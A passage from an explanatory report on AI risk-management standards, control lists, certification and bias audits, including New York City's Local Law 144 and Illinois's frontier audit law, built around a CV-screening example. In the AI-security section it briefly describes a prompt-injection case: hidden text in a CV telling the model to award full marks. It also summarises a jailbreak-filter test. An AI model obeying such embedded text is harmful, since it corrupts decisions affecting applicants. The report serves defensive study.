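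2. The Statement of Applicability, with the second reading and the reason for it.
3. The treatment plan, with a named owner, a start date and the expected result.
4. The head of recruitment's approval of the plan and acceptance of the residual risk.
5. Training records for the recruiters who do the rereading.
6. Logs of the CVs they reread and the decisions they changed.
7. The employer's check that the treatment worked.

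The seventh record is compulsory. Under clause 8.1, the firm must monitor the effectiveness of its controls and consider corrective action if they don't achieve the intended results. Under clause 8.3, it must verify that the treatment plan is effective and review any treatment that isn't. An auditor can therefore fail a firm that never checked whether its controls were effective.

The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which a firm carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. This definition combines the second and third claims, so what counts as a check depends on what the firm planned. Because the firm writes the plan, it also decides how easy the plan is to meet. If the employer's planned result was "recruiters reread all borderline CVs", it can use the logs to prove that it succeeded. If the planned result was "at most 40 wrong rejections a month",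 it needs the planted CVs or some other test.

Manimbo and Sigman list model performance drift, bias scores and completeness of documentation as indicators of a firm's maturity. The first two measure the model, but neither isolates a control's effect. Complete documentation is evidence only that controls exist.

### Why a warning ranks last

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a firm choose whichever risk treatment it considers appropriate, while product-safety standards set an order of preference. Most of clause 9 of prEN 18228, the draft European standard on AI risk management, concerns a "hierarchy of risk control", judging by iTeh Standards' copy of the table of contents. VDE, a German electrical engineering association that also sells advice on the subject, puts inherently safe design first, then protective measures, then user information and training (*Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems*, 2026).

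The reasoning comes from older standards. According to ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, protection built into a product is likely to remain effective, while even well-designed guards can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow the information they are given. Guide 51 therefore forbids substituting information for the other measures. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* gives a medical example of each kind of measure. A manufacturer can make a single-use device physically impossible to reuse, cover parts that could give a shock, or print a warning.

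For the career gaps that cause 30 of the tool's 80 wrong rejections, the order might look like this:

| Order | Measure | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design | The tool removes employment dates before the model reads the CV | Software that finds the dates |
| 2. Protection | A recruiter rereads CVs just below the cut-off | A person who notices the error |
| 3. Information | The manual warns that the tool may mark down career gaps | A person who reads, remembers and acts on the warning |

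In the employer's original process, the warning would achieve nothing, because recruiters never opened a CV that scored below the cut-off. Suppose the employer let them open these CVs, 80% of recruiters read the manual, half of those remembered the warning when it mattered, and half of those had time to act on it. The warning would then work 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of the time, saving 6 of the 30. It also relies on recruiters, who lose nothing by ignoring it, while the applicants who suffer the harm never see the manual.

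The wording of Article 9 of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, suggests an order of priority among measures, although VDE says there is none. The duty to reduce risks through design comes first, followed by mitigation and control measures for risks that "cannot be eliminated", then information and, where appropriate, training for deployers. The Article doesn't use the word "priority", but a vendor that could remove the dates from CVs would struggle to justify a warning as its only measure.

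The order is less reliable for AI than for machines. A blade inside a casing stays there, but a vendor that retrains a model to ignore career gaps may lose the improvement when the model's developer releases an update. A separate step that strips out the dates would remain in place after the update, but the model might still infer a gap from a line such as "returned to work after raising twins". A design measure therefore needs testing as much as a guard does, and again after each update.

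It can also cause new errors. Without dates, the tool can't tell whether an applicant last wrote software in 2025 or 2005. If the change saved 27 of the 30 people with career gaps but led the tool to reject 35 other good applicants, the total would rise from 80 to 88. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check for this. As BSI explains, they must also verify separately that a measure is in place and that it works, and keep both results in the risk management file. This rule is clearer than ISO/IEC 42001's because a record that the measure is in place doesn't count as evidence that it works.

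### Control lists for AI security and agents

Other bodies have written longer or more technical lists, mostly to protect AI systems from attack or to keep AI agents within bounds.

NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of more than 1,000 security controls and enhancements. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, an overlay is a fully specified set of controls, tailored from a standard baseline to suit one kind of system, with guidance on how to apply them. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) plans five volumes: an overview and one each on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. NIST intended to finish all five in 2027, so the total number of controls was not yet settled in 2026.

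DHInsights, a news site, gives CV screening as an example of predictive AI. But the vendor built its tool on a language model, which the generative overlay covers, so the tool may need both overlays. Neither would deal with most of the tool's errors, because the overlays protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, as NIST explains. Hidden text in a CV that tells the model to award full marks is an attack on integrity, but a tool can be secure and still mark down career gaps.

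NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary draft published in December 2025, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The framework has 106 subcategories, worded as outcomes, and the profile indicates which deserve priority in each area. The profile doesn't prescribe controls or ways to test whether they work.

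The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in 2025, with 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Many of the objectives require a firm to define, apply and review policies and procedures, much like the association's older matrix for cloud services. A companion questionnaire lets a firm report on its own controls. The matrix is also the basis for STAR for AI, a scheme that, according to Manimbo and Sigman, adds security checks to a firm's existing ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 programme.

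AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for these agents. It had about 50 requirements when it appeared in 2025, and the company revises it every quarter. Manimbo and Sigman describe it as combining governance with technical evaluation. Among other things, it calls for outside testers to try to make an agent produce harmful output, invent facts or misuse the software it can operate. An insurer has a financial reason to care whether these tests predict losses, but mainly losses that lead to a claim.

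| List | Author | Size | Does it require tests of effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A | ISO and IEC | 38 controls | The clauses do, but they specify no method |
| Control overlays | NIST | Selections from more than 1,000 controls and enhancements | The guide to assessing SP 800-53 controls covers outcomes |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST | 106 outcomes | No |
| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance | 243 control objectives | Mostly asks about policies and procedures |
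| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | About 50 requirements | Yes, by outside testers |

AIUC-1 comes closest to testing whether controls work. Its tests measure how often an agent fails with all its controls switched on, which is what a buyer most needs to know, but they don't show which controls prevent failures. To find that out, testers have to run the same attacks with and without each control.

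### Two checks that miss the same errors

Firms often use several controls in a row, and their combined effect depends on whether they miss the same errors. Suppose the tool would wrongly reject 1,000 applicants, and the employer adds two checks that each catch 90% of wrong rejections. The first catches 900. If the checks fail independently, the second catches 90 of the remaining 100, so 10 applicants (1%) are still wrongly rejected.

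Now suppose the second check catches only half of the errors the first misses. Then 50 people, or 5%, are harmed, five times as many as before. The second check can still catch 90% of all errors when the employer tests it alone, because it catches 850 of the 900 that the first check also catches and 50 of the 100 that the first misses. Testing the checks separately would therefore give the same results as before.

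In general, if each check misses a share *m* of errors and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

With *m* at 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. A correlation of 0 gives 1%, about 0.44 gives 5%, and 1 gives 10%, in which case the second check adds nothing.

Checks tend to fail together when they share a cause of error. If the software that extracts text from CVs garbles a page, a recruiter and a second AI model that both read the extracted text will underrate the applicant. Two models with similar training may both penalise career gaps. A recruiter who can see the tool's score may defer to it, which is known as automation bias. Giving the recruiter the original file and hiding the score would remove two of these causes with little effort.

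A Statement of Applicability and the AI Controls Matrix questionnaire would each have the same two lines in both cases, and separate test reports would show 90% for each check. To tell the cases apart, an auditor would have to ask how well the second check catches the errors that the first one missed.

A fairly small test can show whether the second check is independent of the first. Out of 20 errors that the first check missed, an independent second check should catch about 18, and one that catches only half should catch about 10. If the employer treats 15 or more as a sign of independence, it will wrongly clear the weaker check about 2% of the time and wrongly fail the independent one about 1% of the time. Finding the 20 errors is harder, because the first check misses only a tenth of wrong rejections and the employer therefore needs about 200 known ones to start with. Checking 5,000 decisions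 a month from across the vendor's customers, before anyone corrects them, would find about 20 wrong rejections a month, so collecting 200 would take about ten months.

### Do controls reduce harm?

Testers can measure the effect of a single technical control. In 2025 Anthropic ran 10,000 artificial attack prompts against a version of its Claude model with and without filters meant to block help with dangerous weapons. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them, while refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. This is good evidence that the filters stop such prompts, but it doesn't show how many real attackers they stop, since a determined attacker can keep trying new prompts or use another company's model.

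It is harder to tell whether a firm that adopts a whole list of controls harms fewer people. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't guarantee that it will. According to the introduction that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, a firm benefits from conforming because it can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability. Manimbo and Sigman also report benefits to the firm: those with clear, verifiable controls win customers faster and close sales with less friction.

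Researchers have had longer to study older standards and checklists, with mixed results. Levine and Toffel (2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies with and without ISO 9001, the quality management standard. Injury rates fell slightly at companies that adopted the standard, but the total cost of injuries did not fall. The adopters also survived longer and grew faster, which may mean that well-run firms are more likely to seek certification.

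Surgery is a closer comparison because hospitals count deaths. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item safety checklist at eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Ontario then required its hospitals to report whether they used such checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 of these hospitals, which reported using the checklist in almost every operation, and found that the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough to be chance. Ontario's rate was already lower, so there was less room for improvement. But staff may also use a checklist differently when they help to introduce it than when they have to report ticking it, and no one can tell from the reports how a hospital's staff use it.

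A similar study of AI controls would need firms that use comparable tools, some with the controls and some without, and a count of harm that doesn't depend on how hard each firm looks for it. Incident databases can't provide that count, because firms that monitor well record more of their own faults.

### Why firms should use the lists anyway

Lists of controls help organisations notice the ones they have forgotten. An employer that has thought hard about bias may never have considered how a rejected applicant would complain, and it would find that gap in an afternoon by comparing its plans with Annex A. The lists are most useful to small firms, which can't afford a specialist in each of the nine groups of controls.

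For very rare harms, controls may also be the only thing an auditor can examine, because nobody can run the millions of failure-free tests that direct proof would take. An auditor can check that the developer limits access to the model, filters dangerous requests and has rehearsed switching the model off. This is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate, but it is better than waiting for the harm to occur.

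The main danger of a list is that organisations will favour the controls that are easiest to document. An employer could spend its whole budget on policies and meeting minutes and have none left for rereading CVs. Adding more controls or writing longer justifications doesn't solve this.

A better remedy is to add the expected effect, the test and the latest result to each important line of the Statement of Applicability. For the second reading, the employer could write that it expects wrong rejections to fall from 80 to 40 a month, that it plants 100 CVs every quarter, and that recruiters rescued 50 of them in the last test. Reading the planted CVs takes five hours and costs £125, about 2% of the £7,500 that the employer spends on rereading each quarter. Some controls, such as an annual policy review, don't need such a test because nobody can measure how many applicants they save. But an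 auditor should expect to find a number beside any control that the employer relies on to bring a risk within its limit.

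## Audit and certification of a firm's AI risk work

An employer that buys a recruitment tool has to rely on someone else's check because it can't inspect the vendor's files, and a rejected applicant is in the same position with the employer. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the European quality management standard for AI providers, defines an audit as a systematic, independent process of obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far it meets the audit criteria (reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Under this definition, the firm itself, a customer or an outside body can carry out the audit. A buyer who hears that a tool "passed an audit" therefore still needs to know who carried it out and against what criteria.

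### Kinds of audit, and who relies on them

| Check | Who does it | Who relies on it | What a favourable result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The firm, or someone it hires | Its managers | The firm follows its own rules and the standards it has adopted |
| Second-party audit | A customer, or someone acting for it | That customer | The supplier meets the contract |
| Certification | An independent certification body | Customers and insurers | A management system meets a standard, within a stated scope |
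| Accreditation | A recognised body, such as UKAS in Britain | Anyone who relies on certificates | The certification body is competent to certify |
| ISAE 3000 engagement | An accountant or other assurance practitioner | Readers of the firm's statement | The statement is right in all important respects, or the practitioner found no reason to doubt it |
| SOC 2 report | A licensed accountant | The firm's business customers | Controls over security and related matters meet set criteria |
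| EU conformity assessment | The provider or, for some systems, an outside body | Authorities and deployers | The AI system meets the AI Act's requirements |

ISAE 3000 is an international standard for checking statements other than past financial accounts. If the employer published a claim that its tool had wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of applicants that year, an accountant could examine it at either of two levels, which readers often confuse. "Reasonable assurance" takes more work and ends in an opinion that the claim is fairly stated. "Limited assurance" ends in a statement that nothing came to the accountant's attention to suggest the claim was wrong.

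SOC 2 is a US reporting scheme for companies that handle other firms' data. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A recruitment vendor could earn a clean Type 2 report on security while its tool marked down every applicant with a career gap.

Only EU conformity assessment ends in a conclusion about the AI system itself. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes its two routes. Providers of most high-risk systems, including the recruitment vendor, assess themselves under Annex VI of the AI Act. Under Annex VII, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, assesses certain biometric identification systems. A European buyer of the recruitment tool may therefore see an independent certificate for the vendor's processes but only a declaration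 signed by the vendor for the tool itself.

### How a firm gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The procedure for certifying how the employer manages AI in recruitment comes mostly from ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015), which covers the certification of management systems of every kind.

1. The employer states the scope, meaning the activities, sites and AI systems that its management system covers. It might choose "AI used in recruitment at the London office".
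2. The certification body works out how many days the audit needs and picks auditors who know the field.
3. In Stage 1, the auditors review documents, including the AI policy, the risk assessment, the Statement of Applicability and the results of internal audits. They decide whether the employer is ready for Stage 2.
4. In Stage 2, usually on site, they interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe.
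5. They grade each failure to meet a requirement. A major nonconformity affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and a minor one doesn't. The employer has to correct the major ones, and produce an acceptable plan for the minor ones, before it can have a certificate.
6. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate, which lasts three years.
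7. Auditors return at least once a calendar year for a shorter surveillance audit. They audit the whole system again before the three years are up.

Suppose the auditors find that one quarterly review has no signed minutes, and that the employer never checked whether its second reading of borderline CVs reversed any wrong rejections. They would probably grade the missing minutes as a minor nonconformity. The unchecked second reading is more likely to be a major one, because the employer relies on it to bring wrong rejections within its limit and ISO/IEC 42001 requires firms to verify that such risk treatments work. The employer could clear this finding by planting test CVs and recording the result.

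Sampling limits what the auditors can find. The employer's recruiters reread 24,000 CVs a year. If they had skipped 5% of them, auditors who checked 30 randomly chosen records would find no skipped CV 21% of the time.

The findings do not have to include the tool's error rate. An employer that set its limit for wrongful rejections at 5% of applicants could wrongly reject 800 people a month and hold the same certificate as one that wrongly rejects 80.

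### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certification bodies

ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds requirements for bodies that certify firms to ISO/IEC 42001. The audit team needs to understand both auditing and AI, including how firms build and test AI systems and how those systems can affect people. The standard also covers how to calculate the length of an audit, which matters because a certification body can undercut its rivals by sending fewer people for fewer days. The general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 still apply, so the body can't sell a client advice on building a management system and then certify that system.

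Accreditation bodies can use the two standards together to decide whether a certification body is competent. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023 and ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, so the bodies that issued the earliest certificates had only the general rules to follow. Some bodies issue certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should check whether the issuer is accredited.

This arrangement does not require an auditor to run CVs through the tool. The certificate covers a management system within a stated scope, which the firm chooses. A vendor might certify the management of its customer-support chatbot, leave out the CV tool, and put the certificate on its home page. The buyer can find this out by reading the scope on the certificate and learn more from the Statement of Applicability, which vendors often share on request.

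Press releases are a poor basis for counting certificates because many firms never announce their certificates, few announce that one has lapsed, and some use "certified", "compliant" and "aligned" interchangeably. The records of accredited certification bodies would give a better count. ISO draws on such records for its yearly survey of certificates, and buyers can look up individual certificates in the IAF CertSearch database. Neither source covers unaccredited certificates. Even a complete count would only show how many organisations have a working management system, which doesn't establish that their products are safe.

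Certification under AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents, is closer to a product test. An audit firm approved by the company examines the evidence for each requirement, and testers attack the agent. The certificate lasts one year, but the agent's maker has to repeat the technical tests every quarter to keep it, which suits a product that changes monthly. The weakness is that one company writes the standard, approves the auditors and arranges the insurance, with no national accreditation body above it. If the company or its partners have to pay claims, it has a reason to make the certificate hard to get, but it also earns more if more firms want one.

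### EN 18286 and the AI Act

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and EN 18286 sets out what that system must contain. The standard applies to the vendor of a recruitment tool, not to the employer that uses it. The clauses in the October 2025 draft cover a strategy for complying with the law, design, testing, data, suppliers, changes after release, post-market monitoring, serious incidents and corrective action.

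In ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, quality depends largely on what customers need. CEN explains that in the draft EN 18286, quality can be understood as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. Under that reading, a vendor whose tool satisfied every customer but broke the Act's rules on data would still have a quality problem.

This is the main reason ISO/IEC 42001 wasn't enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that ISO/IEC 42001 helps a firm set up a management system, but that its goals and definitions don't match what the Act requires. Smith dates this view to May 2024, when the Commission's AI Office indicated that the standard didn't fully match the final text of the law. He adds that a standard written for the Act can't leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as which controls to select from a list. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a provider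 can leave out a control if it justifies the omission, but it can't opt out of a legal duty to report serious incidents.

A vendor that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate needn't start again, because an annex to the draft maps the clauses of the two standards to each other. The vendor would have to add anything the Act requires that the vendor's own objectives didn't cover.

EN 18286 is the first published standard in support of the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission cited it in the Official Journal in October, in a decision that Digital Policy Alert identifies as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from the Spanish engineering news site Ingenieros.es. By then, the standards bodies had also missed an extended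 deadline of August 2025, and European Parliament Research reported on 21 October that the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development.

Citation gives a presumption of conformity only for the duties that EN 18286 covers. The Act's requirements on risk management, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy are in other articles, which do not yet have their own standards. The vendor can be presumed to run a proper process for testing accuracy and still have to prove, without a cited standard, that the tool is accurate enough.

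The draft defines monitoring as "repeatedly determining the status" of a system, process or activity. This rules out a single check but sets no minimum frequency, so an auditor would have to rely on the detailed clauses and the vendor's own plan.

### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of a legal requirement for outside audits of AI. Since July 2023, employers there may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

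The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the impact ratio as the selection rate for a category divided by the rate for the most selected category. If a tool selects 21% of one group and 30% of the most selected group, the ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The department's worked example includes 23 ratios.

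Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 or 0.20 and still comply, and the auditor has no basis in the law for failing the tool. Anti-discrimination law and its four-fifths rule of thumb still apply.

Auditors even have some choice in how they calculate the ratio. For a tool that scores candidates instead of selecting them, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 48% of the 9,000 women who apply to the employer in the example score above the median. Since half of all 20,000 applicants do, 51.6% of the 11,000 men must, and the ratio is 0.93. But recruiters read only CVs above a much higher cut-off, which 18% of the women and 24% of the men clear, a ratio of 0.75. If the auditor treats the product as a scoring tool, the published ratio is 0.93.

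An employer can also use an audit that pools data from several of the vendor's customers, as long as the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If women's ratio were 0.90 at forty-nine customers of equal size and 0.60 at the fiftieth, the fiftieth employer could publish the pooled ratio of about 0.89.

### What the New York audits found

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted a report. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent low-paid work.

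The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer is covered only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, so two firms can use the same tool and reach different answers. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, is exempt or uses no such tool, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

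The published ratios looked good, with only nine of 386 below 0.80. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later examined all the audits that could be found up to November 2024, 116 in 44 reports, and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.80. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a single audit can contain many ratios. If 2.3% of ratios fall below 0.80, as in the earlier study, independently of one another, an audit with 23 ratios has a 42% chance of containing at least one below 0.80.

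A low ratio can also result from a small sample. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids such jumps, but the smallest groups often get no ratio.

Auditors also disagreed about the formula. Each group is compared with the one selected at the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one above 1 in 54% of the audits. The auditors generally differed over which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose the tool that selects 30% of one large group and 21% of another also selects 6 of 15 people (40%) in a very small group. Working from the same records, an auditor who compares every group with the small one would report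 ratios of 0.75, 0.53 and 1.00, while one who rules it out as the comparison group would report 1.00, 0.70 and 1.33.

Missing data made the figures less certain still. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. If *x* applicants are unknown, and a group has *a* known applicants of whom the tool selected *s*, the group's true selection rate must lie between

*s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

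In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and another 250 applicants had unknown demographics. If all 250 were Black, their group's selection rate could be from 27% to 66%, and the reported ratio of 0.84 could be from 0.51 to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that their own bounds rest on this extreme assumption, under which 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.80. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

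Some audits had almost no connection with real hiring. The rule allows invented "test data" when there isn't enough historical data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, which tends to give every group similar results whatever the tool does.

### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools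 to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department.

The calls matter because the department relied on complaints to enforce the law. Applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain, and those who did know would probably have had their calls misdirected. The department also hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It accepted most of the recommendations and promised, among other things, to ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, expect stronger enforcement as a result. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells the audits that the law requires and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

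### Illinois and the frontier audits of 2028

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. From 1 January 2028, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must pay for an independent audit every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement in its RAISE Act, but it was dropped during later negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

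The audit criteria come mostly from the developer. Each developer publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer has followed it. If the developer has committed to testing every new model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons, the auditor can compare test dates with release dates. A commitment to "appropriate safeguards" is too vague to check in this way. A developer can therefore make its audit easier by promising less, though it has to do so in public.

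Under the Act, the auditor's method is supposed to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In US accounting, generally accepted auditing standards cover how to plan an audit and gather evidence, while separate rules, called generally accepted accounting principles, define what counts as correct accounts. Frontier AI has no equivalent of those accounting principles, so an auditor could follow every auditing standard and still have only the developer's framework to audit against.

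Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the statute describes a profession that doesn't exist. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. There is some precedent for making the law first. In 1933, Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies that sold shares to the public, several years before the accounting profession started to issue formal bulletins on accounting principles. But accountants already existed in large numbers. A market can form quickly, since 11 firms in New York City were publishing bias audits within about 16 months of the start of the city's bias audit law. The quality of those audits is a reason to settle the criteria before 2028.

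The public will see only a "high-level summary", which the developer must post within 30 days of receiving the report. The state's Attorney General enforces the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the company may worry more about an unfavorable summary.

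### Who pays the auditor

In almost all these arrangements, the firm under audit chooses and pays the auditor. New York City bars auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. Illinois forbids the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. Under either rule, an auditor may still hope that the firm will hire it again the next year. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor awarded "passed" on various standards even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. They found no published audit in which that auditor gave a failing result.

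Reputation was evidently not enough to keep pollution auditors honest in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire their own. Defenders of this usual arrangement argue that auditors need a reputation for honesty to stay in business. Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested that claim by changing the arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

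A city could copy this for hiring tools by charging employers a fee, using the money to pay randomly assigned auditors, and repeating one audit in ten. Random assignment would achieve less for frontier models, since perhaps only a few firms could audit them, but paying auditors centrally and rechecking their work would still help.

### What the auditor can see

An employer's auditor usually has no access to the vendor's software or training data, as Wright and colleagues point out. The law binds the employer, but the vendor holds much of what the auditor needs. Vendors object that full access would expose trade secrets and applicants' private information. Those concerns justify securing the access rather than refusing it, since financial auditors already handle secrets under a duty of confidentiality. Some tests also require less than full access. Calculating an impact ratio requires outcomes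 and demographic data, and testing how the software treats career gaps requires the ability to submit CVs to the current version. The auditor needs training data only to explain a bad result. The simplest remedy is a clause in the contract of sale that gives the employer's auditor this access.

### When an honest audit is a legal risk

An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 gives potential plaintiffs evidence of discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a lawsuit can cost far more. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.80. If so, the nine low ratios out of 386 came from a sample skewed toward better results. DLA Piper advises employers to consider having lawyers review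 their existing audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps the findings from opponents in court.

One answer is a safe harbour, a rule that an employer can't be sued over results it publishes in good faith. This would encourage honest publication, but it would also stop applicants whom the tool treated unlawfully from bringing claims, and an employer could gain immunity by paying for an audit. A narrower version would spare the employer regulatory fines if it published a bad result and fixed the cause within, say, 90 days, but would still let applicants bring claims. Larger fines for hiding an audit would also encourage publication. Requiring auditors to send each report directly to the city would help too, because the employer could no longer decide whether to publish after seeing the result.

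## What consultancies have published as best practice

Illinois will require auditors of frontier AI developers to follow "best practices", and consultancies sell these to clients. Deloitte, for example, promises that its framework will give companies confidence that their AI is "aligned to legal best practice". Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC are the four largest accounting firms, and all also sell advice on AI. McKinsey sells advice but doesn't audit accounts.

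### Four meanings of "best practice"

"Best practice" can mean what most firms do, what leading firms do, what experts advise, or what someone has shown to work. For example, an employer might take a second look at CVs that score just below the cut-off. If only three in ten employers do this, it isn't common practice, though the most admired employers may do it and experts may recommend it. Showing that it works requires something like a test with planted CVs. A consultant who calls the second look best practice may have that evidence, or may only have seen a well-known company do it.

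The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which supervises auditors, distinguishes some of these meanings. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) of software at the largest audit firms defines "common practice" as similar approaches across those firms. It defines "good practice" as approaches that the reviewers considered innovative or efficient, and neither definition requires evidence that audits improved.

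McKinsey bases its "best practices" on what leading firms do. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) lists eleven practices that are more common among "AI high performers", the 92 respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and with "significant" value. The practices include spending more than 15% of the technology budget on AI and counting employees' use of AI in performance reviews. Only one of the eleven, deciding when a person has to check a model's output, deals directly with errors.

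Copying successful companies has disappointed people before. Tom Peters and Robert Waterman, who had done their research at McKinsey, held up 43 companies as models in *In Search of Excellence* (1982). Two years later, *BusinessWeek* reported that about a third of them were in trouble. Tinkoff and colleagues do compare their 92 high performers with 1,429 other respondents, but a single survey can't establish whether the practices made companies profitable or whether companies could fund them because they were already profitable.

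### "State of the art"

In safety standards, "state of the art" means generally accepted good practice. Article 8 of the AI Act likewise requires providers of high-risk systems to take the "generally acknowledged" state of the art into account. But AI researchers use the phrase for the best result achieved so far, so a vendor that advertises "state-of-the-art bias testing" may mean a new method that nobody else uses.

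An auditor can usually consult standards, textbooks and competitors' products to find out what is generally accepted. That is harder for AI monitoring, where NIST found in 2026 that best practices were only beginning to form.

An industry can also accept a bad practice. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable after their barges sank in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio that could have picked up the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply one, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. By the same reasoning, a recruitment vendor that never tests how its tool treats career gaps couldn't excuse itself by showing that its competitors don't test for this either.

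### The frameworks side by side

Deloitte's *Trustworthy AI* page refers to safeguards across "seven key dimensions" but lists six: transparency, fairness, reliability, privacy, safety, and being "responsible and accountable". The total is seven if "responsible" and "accountable" count separately. Deloitte's Belgian office counts six. The framework also had six dimensions when Deloitte launched it in 2020, offering "a common language" for managing AI risk.

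KPMG (2026) has ten "ethical pillars": sustainability, fairness, safety, transparency, accountability, explainability, reliability, data, privacy and security. EY's principles include accountability, data protection, reliability and security. PwC has used five dimensions since 2019: governance; ethics and regulation; explainability; robustness and security; and bias and fairness.

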